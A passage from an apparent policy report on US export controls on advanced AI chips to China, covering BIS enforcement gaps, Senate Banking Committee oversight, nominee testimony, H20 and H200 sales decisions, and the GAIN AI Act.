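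The administration itself was divided over whether there had been a gap at all, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026). Feith told the committee that Chinese subsidiaries had apparently been able to buy servers full of Blackwells, Nvidia's leading chips. The law firm Greenberg Traurig (2026) argued that BIS's policy had not changed any requirement from before 2025, but that confusion across the industry could have led companies to break the rules by accident.

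BIS's reading of the text is stronger because the license requirement remained in the regulations. But the requirement was in the same paragraph as the worldwide requirement that BIS had said it would not enforce, and GAO had described the May 2025 policy as a blanket one. An exporter could reasonably have concluded that no license was necessary, and this gap in enforcement could let chips through.

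The number of chips that went to Chinese subsidiaries is unknown. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research group, noted that purchase orders to Southeast Asia had surged over the previous year (FDD 2026), but the region was also in the middle of a data center boom, which could account for some of the orders.

Warren and Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat on the committee, responded in the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren and Kim Statement on Trump Administration Failure*. They said the administration might have "inadvertently allowed" the most advanced US chips to reach Chinese companies. They also called for Lutnick to testify before the committee, though as members of the minority they could not compel him to.

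At a House hearing on July 14, Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, pressed Kessler on why the guidance appeared to let Chinese companies keep Blackwell chips they had already obtained, according to the legislative news service Legis1.

### The foundry gap

In her July 17, 2026, letter to Kessler, Warren accepted that the May guidance had closed the subsidiary loophole but argued that another remained for foundries. The Foundry Due Diligence Rule still specified which chips foundries should treat as controlled, but the license requirement came from the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS had stopped enforcing in May 2025. Warren reasoned that a foundry could therefore ship advanced chips to an unvetted intermediary in a third country without BIS enforcing the license requirement, and that it had less reason to carry out due diligence checks.

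Warren said this recreated the conditions in which Huawei had obtained chips from TSMC. Her letter, which the Senate Banking Committee published, cited a news report that an unknown number of advanced chips might be reaching China through the gap, but it did not identify any such shipment.

According to Warren, Kessler testified at the July 14 House hearing that a chipmaker would violate US controls if it supplied advanced AI chips to a Chinese front company. This is consistent with the May guidance, which requires a license for any buyer with a Chinese ultimate parent. But front companies hide their parents, and a control on Chinese-owned buyers leaves the foundry to find out who owns its customer. The Foundry Due Diligence Rule, by contrast, was meant to make the foundry treat the chip as controlled until the checks were done. Kessler's answer dealt with liability after a diversion. He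 did not say whether BIS was enforcing the requirement meant to prevent one, and Warren complained about this omission.

John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on China, raised the same problem even though he supported dropping the Diffusion Rule. In a letter described in the committee's *Moolenaar* (2026), published on August 10, he called it an "ambiguity" and said many companies already appeared to assume that the license requirement still applied. If so, few chips may have escaped the requirement. He still wanted BIS to rule out the looser reading, which companies could use as a defense in future enforcement cases. He suggested that BIS either issue guidance like that of May 31 or formally repeal the Diffusion Rule and write a separate worldwide license requirement for foundries.

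BIS had passed up an opportunity to address the foundry rule in June. BIS's *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026), dated June 17, answers only one question, confirming that the May guidance covers products containing the chips as well as the chips themselves. The document does not mention foundries, although BIS first posted it under a file name beginning "fdd-faqs", apparently short for "Foundry Due Diligence". The name suggests that BIS had at least planned to answer questions about the foundry rule. According to Warren, BIS later renamed the file without explanation. She also cited a Politico report that Commerce had dropped tighter guidance for chipmakers.

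Warren used her right under ECRA to demand the drafts and five other sets of records by August 7. The other records included BIS's letters and advisory opinions to companies since May 13, 2025, and all license applications and decisions under the foundry rule. The letters to companies could settle much of the dispute. Warren was right if BIS had told foundries that they did not need licenses, but the gap was mostly a matter of confusion if BIS had been telling them that they still did.

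Warren's office announced the demand on July 23 in the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Invokes Power Under Statute* (2026). Before his confirmation, Kessler had promised to comply with the ECRA provision. When Warren asked whether he would answer all her requests fully and on time, he had written, "Yes, subject to practical constraints."

### The formal repeal in November 2026

BIS repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule in a new rule that took effect on November 19, 2026. The new rule removed several license exceptions and the control on model weights, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster. In its announcement, BIS (2026) said that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the new rule and directed its release, but it did not mention the Diffusion Rule.

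Warren's pressure was not the only possible cause. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) described the rule as the first policy response to a scandal involving Nvidia's former chief executive, Jensen Huang. Morrison Foerster also pointed to worldwide attention to chip diversion and predictions of intense congressional oversight.

The new rule restored the earlier license requirements for three groups of countries, including all those under a US arms embargo. It added Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, but excluded qualifying US companies operating there. It also narrowed the ways a foundry can overcome the presumption that a chip is controlled when the designer lacks BIS approval or authorization. The license requirement that Warren had called missing therefore applied again to Singapore and Malaysia, the two countries she had named, though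 it covered fewer destinations than the Diffusion Rule had.

BIS also addressed remote access, which Kendler had raised with the committee in July 2024. Exporters now need a license if they know their chips will go to a data center providing more than 12 million TPP of computing power, or about 760 H100s, to companies based in China or owned by a Chinese parent. This limits who can use overseas data centers and partly provides the safeguards Warren and Rounds had wanted. But none of the four main changes that Morrison Foerster listed would require or encourage companies to keep their computing in the United States.

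## BIS nominees and chip sales to China in 2025

Republicans held 13 of the committee's 24 seats in 2025, so Warren relied on written questions to nominees, letters to the administration and Nvidia, and any Republicans who would join her. Her main ally on chip sales to China was Jim Banks of Indiana, who joined the Senate that January.

Most of the argument was about chips the government might let Nvidia sell, first the H20 and, by the end of the year, the much more powerful H200. Senators agreed more easily about smuggling, but they did not question Nvidia's chief executive about it at a public hearing until December 2026.

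### What the nominees promised

In 2025, Trump nominated three people to the Senate-confirmed posts at BIS. The committee examined each alongside at least three nominees for unrelated jobs, so most of the detail is in the BIS nominees' written answers.

| Nominee | Post | Hearing | Committee vote | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jeffrey Kessler | Under secretary, head of BIS | February 27 | Approved on party lines, March 6 | Confirmed 54–45, March 13 |
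| Landon Heid | Assistant secretary, licensing and rules | April 10 | Approved 13–11, May 6 | Withdrawn by Trump in September |
| David Peters | Assistant secretary, enforcement | June 12 | Approved 13–11, July 23 | Confirmed later in 2025 |

On the eve of Kessler's hearing, Warren called for restrictions on "powerful inference chips like the H20" in a letter to him that the Senate Banking Committee published. Inference means running a finished AI model. But she did not mention the H20 in the letter's questions or in the longer list she sent after the hearing, so Kessler never had to give a written position on it.

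She did ask Kessler whether he would ever relax controls on a technology like semiconductors at the request of China's president, Xi Jinping, and he answered "No." In her letter, she noted that Trump had restored the Chinese telecommunications company ZTE's access to American technology in 2018 at Xi's request.

That was his firmest commitment. He agreed with many of Warren's aims but accepted none of her deadlines:

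- Warren wanted BIS to update its chip and chipmaking controls at least once a year. Kessler said it should do so "on a regular basis".
- She wanted a report within 180 days on what BIS needed to catch violators. He said he would welcome the chance to consult the committee.
- She asked him to revoke any remaining licenses for Huawei and SMIC, a large Chinese chipmaker, if they had broken US law by making advanced chips with American technology. He declined to prejudge the case but promised to review it.

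Kessler was more forceful about enforcement in person. He called TSMC's reported production of hundreds of thousands of chips for Huawei "a huge concern", Freifeld reported for Reuters. The committee approved him along party lines, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Kessler Confirmed to Lead BIS* (2025). The full Senate confirmed him 54–45, according to the Congressional Record's *Vote on Kessler Nomination* (2025). Republicans held 53 seats, so at least one senator from outside the party voted for him.

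Heid was closer to Warren on chips. He had worked for the House Select Committee on China, which had backed worldwide restrictions on AI chips. Heid called BIS "a national security agency", gave the same answer, "No", to the question about Xi, and said he would work to stop China from getting advanced AI technology through imports or remote access. He answered "Yes" when Warren asked for timely and comprehensive responses to requests under ECRA, whereas Kessler had promised only to comply with the statute.

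Every Democrat on the committee still voted against Heid. Warren objected that he would not rule out lifting controls aimed at Russia's war effort, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Export Admin Nominee Advances, Eyes Frequent Updates to Export Controls*.

The nomination never reached a confirmation vote. The White House's *Nominations Sent to the Senate* (2025) lists its withdrawal without giving a reason. Freifeld quoted Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, who feared that the administration planned to further weaken restrictions on chip sales to China. McGuire was guessing, and neither the White House nor Heid would comment. The committee held a hearing on another nominee for the post, Abby Warren, on July 23, 2026 (Senate Banking Committee, 2026).

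Peters's hearing came soon after Trump had announced AI deals with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Warren asked him whether the United States needed robust safeguards to keep those countries from passing chips on to China. She got no clear answer, so she asked again in writing for a yes or no answer. Peters replied in *Questions for Mr. David Peters* (2025) that he shared her concern about diversion but that the Office of Export Administration was responsible for writing rules.

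When Warren asked whether safeguards were necessary, Peters referred her to the BIS office that Heid had been nominated to run, which had no confirmed head. Peters was right about how BIS divides its work, but an enforcement chief can have a view on whether safeguards are necessary without writing the rule. Warren called Peters "woefully unprepared for this role", according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Nominee, Advanced by Senate Panel, Commits to 'Vigorous' Enforcement*. Peters was blunter than Kessler about Huawei and SMIC, answering "Yes" in writing when asked whether they had violated US law.

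Scott supported all three. In his opening statement on February 27, he said that Kessler's experience in trade and national security would help strengthen supply chains and keep the United States ahead in new technologies. When the committee voted on Kessler, Scott said he would be "pivotal in countering the Chinese Communist Party", according to the Senate Banking Committee's *Banking Committee Advances Key Economic, Financial Regulator Nominees* (2025). Scott said Heid would help the country keep its "technological overmatch" over China, and he told the committee in July that Peters would enforce export laws and "hold bad actors accountable".

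Warren could have agreed with most of these reasons for wanting a strong BIS. Scott did not name a chip or a rule in his remarks on the three nominees. He said that confirming Peters and the others considered that day would give Trump and his cabinet the team they needed.

### The H20: restricted in April, allowed in July

Warren returned to the H20 in a letter to Lutnick on April 14, 2025. News reports said Commerce had paused a plan to restrict the chip after Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, attended a $1 million-a-head dinner with Trump. Huang had reportedly promised to build more data centers in the United States. Warren urged Lutnick to impose the restriction immediately, according to the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Urges Commerce Department to Block AI Chip Exports to China* (2025).

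The government had already acted five days before Warren's letter. Nvidia disclosed in a securities filing the day after the letter that officials had told it on April 9 that it would need a license to sell the H20 in China. On April 14 they told the company that the requirement would last indefinitely. The letter therefore cannot have caused the original decision, although Warren could not have known about that decision from public sources.

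The new requirement covered the H20 and any other chip that matched its memory speed or link speed, neither of which the October 2023 limits had restricted. Nvidia said it expected a charge of up to $5.5 billion for unsold chips and purchase commitments.

In May, Warren and Banks questioned Nvidia's plans for a research facility in Shanghai. On July 11, just before Huang traveled to China, they asked him not to meet companies that worked with the Chinese military or were on the US list of restricted parties. They worried that his visit could lend those companies legitimacy, or that the discussions might expose gaps in US controls. Nvidia replied that America wins when its technology sets the global standard.

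Three days later, Nvidia announced that the administration had assured it of licenses for the H20. The license requirement stayed in force, but BIS would now approve applications. In August, Trump confirmed that Nvidia would give the government 15 percent of its revenue from H20 sales to China. The arrangement raised a legal question because ECRA bars BIS from charging a fee in connection with a license application.

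Warren, Senate minority leader Chuck Schumer and three other Democrats protested to Lutnick in a July 28 letter that the sales would advance a key adversary's AI capabilities. Some Republicans were also uneasy. Josh Hawley of Missouri, who was not on the Banking Committee but had proposed a ban on AI technology exports to China, called the decision "not my favorite thing", according to Export Compliance Daily's *More Lawmakers Scrutinize Move to Allow H20 Chip Sales to China* (2025).

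### The arguments over selling

Lutnick defended the reversal on television by calling the H20 only Nvidia's fourth-best chip. He wanted to sell Chinese developers enough to keep them dependent on American technology. This argument has some merit, because developers write programs for Nvidia's chips using Nvidia's software, and switching to Huawei means redoing and retesting much of that work. Sales also fund Nvidia's research with money that might otherwise go to a Chinese competitor.

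Warren argued that China could use the chips immediately. In her April letter, she described the H20 as well suited to running AI models on a large scale, which could help China's military and surveillance agencies. She cited reports that ByteDance (the Chinese company behind TikTok) and others had ordered more than a million H20s, far more than China could produce itself. She also argued that Nvidia was serving Chinese companies at the expense of American startups, which were struggling to get chips.

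Lutnick's ranking understated the usefulness of the H20, whose fast memory suited it to the use Warren was worried about. Warren's argument about shortages was weaker for existing chips, because Nvidia had already made many of the H20s in dispute and blocking their sale would not have given American startups the newer Blackwell chips they wanted. The argument is stronger for future production, since chips for China use memory and packaging capacity that could go into chips for Americans.

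China's government discouraged companies from buying the H20, which complicated both sides' predictions. Nvidia sold $4.6 billion of the chips in the quarter when the license requirement began, but reported sales of only about $50 million in the quarter that ended in October. If Beijing was willing to give up the chips to help its own chipmakers, sales were a less reliable way to keep China dependent than Lutnick had suggested. The danger Warren described was also smaller while Chinese companies were not buying the chips.

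Lutnick also linked the reversal to trade talks over Chinese rare-earth magnets, which is relevant to Kessler's written "No" to Warren. A trade concession is not necessarily made at Xi's behest, and it is unclear how much say Kessler had in the decision. Warren's letter had warned specifically about weakening controls for short-term deals, but the wording of her question did not rule one out.

Huang still argued for selling older chips when he appeared before the committee in December 2026. Katie Britt called his position "totally unacceptable", according to *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026). In July 2024 she had pressed Kendler on the opposite risk, that controls would push Chinese companies to develop the technology themselves.

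### The GAIN AI Act

Banks and Warren also tried to change the law. Their bill, the GAIN AI Act, would have given American buyers priority for advanced AI chips. A company that wanted a license to sell such chips to China or another country under a US arms embargo would have had to certify that:

- it had first offered the chips to American buyers
- the sale would not create or lengthen a backlog of American orders
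- it was not offering the foreign buyer better prices or terms

BIS would have had to refuse an application that lacked the certification.

This priority rule would have restricted sales to China without banning them. The restriction would have been tightest when chips were scarce and mattered less as supply caught up, which makes it an odd fit for a national security problem. A right of first refusal on the H20 would also have been of little use to American companies, because they could buy faster chips, but it would have mattered more for the H200, which they wanted.

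Nvidia said the bill addressed a problem that did not exist, because it never deprived American customers in order to serve others. Microsoft, a very large buyer of AI chips that stood to benefit from the priority, supported the bill.

The Senate passed the proposal on October 9, 2025, as part of its annual defense bill. Including it there spared the sponsors a separate vote in the Banking Committee, but it also makes the Senate vote poor evidence of how many senators favored the chip provision. The White House lobbied against the proposal, and House and Senate negotiators left it out of the compromise text released on December 7. The next day, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China and that the government would take 25 percent of the revenue. The H200 has about the same TPP as the H100, more than six times that of the H20.

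By then the committee's Republicans were openly divided. Huang had met privately with them on December 3. Mike Rounds called it a healthy discussion. John Kennedy, who had questioned Kendler about smuggled Nvidia chips in 2024, stayed away and said he did not consider Huang objective about selling chips to China. On December 4, Pete Ricketts and Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, introduced a bill to bar the administration for 30 months from loosening the chip limits. Ricketts had also led the April letter against the AI Diffusion Rule, so he wanted fewer restrictions on friendly countries but firm ones on China.

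The Senate Banking Committee's *Year in Review* (2025), which covers Scott's first year as chairman, lists three of his priorities in the defense bill that became law, and the GAIN AI Act is not one of them. The three are tighter review of foreign land purchases near military bases, an extension of the Defense Production Act, and limits on American investment in Chinese technology, including advanced semiconductors.

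The investment limits are a substantial measure against China, and they fit Scott's older preference for narrow controls. They make it harder for Americans to finance China's chip industry but do not stop Nvidia from selling finished chips to China. On December 18, ten days after the H200 announcement, Scott told Fox Business that the United States needed "an aggressive posture against China".

### From a request for a hearing to Huang's testimony

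On August 7, 2025, an advocacy group wrote to Scott and two House chairmen asking for a hearing on chip smuggling and on whether Nvidia had done enough to prevent it. The letter cited a Financial Times investigation that found at least $1 billion in restricted American chips had reached China that year. It also cited a new criminal case in which prosecutors said the defendants set up a company just after the October 2022 controls and shipped Nvidia chips to China through Malaysia. Huang had said in May that there was no evidence of AI chip diversion.

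Warren received a copy, but only Scott could schedule a committee hearing. After Huang met privately with Republicans that December, she said he should testify in public. He did so exactly a year later, on December 3, 2026. By then, his company faced a scandal over its sales to Megaspeed, a Singapore-based firm.

Huang, who had recently resigned as chief executive and then returned, now told Scott that he believed smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China. He thought the diversion happened after Nvidia sold the chips to computer manufacturers, and said the company had never sold restricted chips to a customer it believed would divert them. A Justice Department official told Mollman and Feldman that there was no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia. Scott said of advanced chips going to China that "that door must be slammed shut", according to Hendrix's (2026) *Transcript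 of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*. His opening statement covered smuggling, intermediaries and remote access, but not whether the government should also stop licensing sales. That was a large omission, because the administration had allowed H200 sales and, as Legis1 reported, officials had confirmed in July that the chips were shipping to China. After questioning Huang, the committee voted to authorize a subpoena for Lutnick in case he failed to appear on December 17, according to CBS News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang faces blistering questions on chip scandal*.
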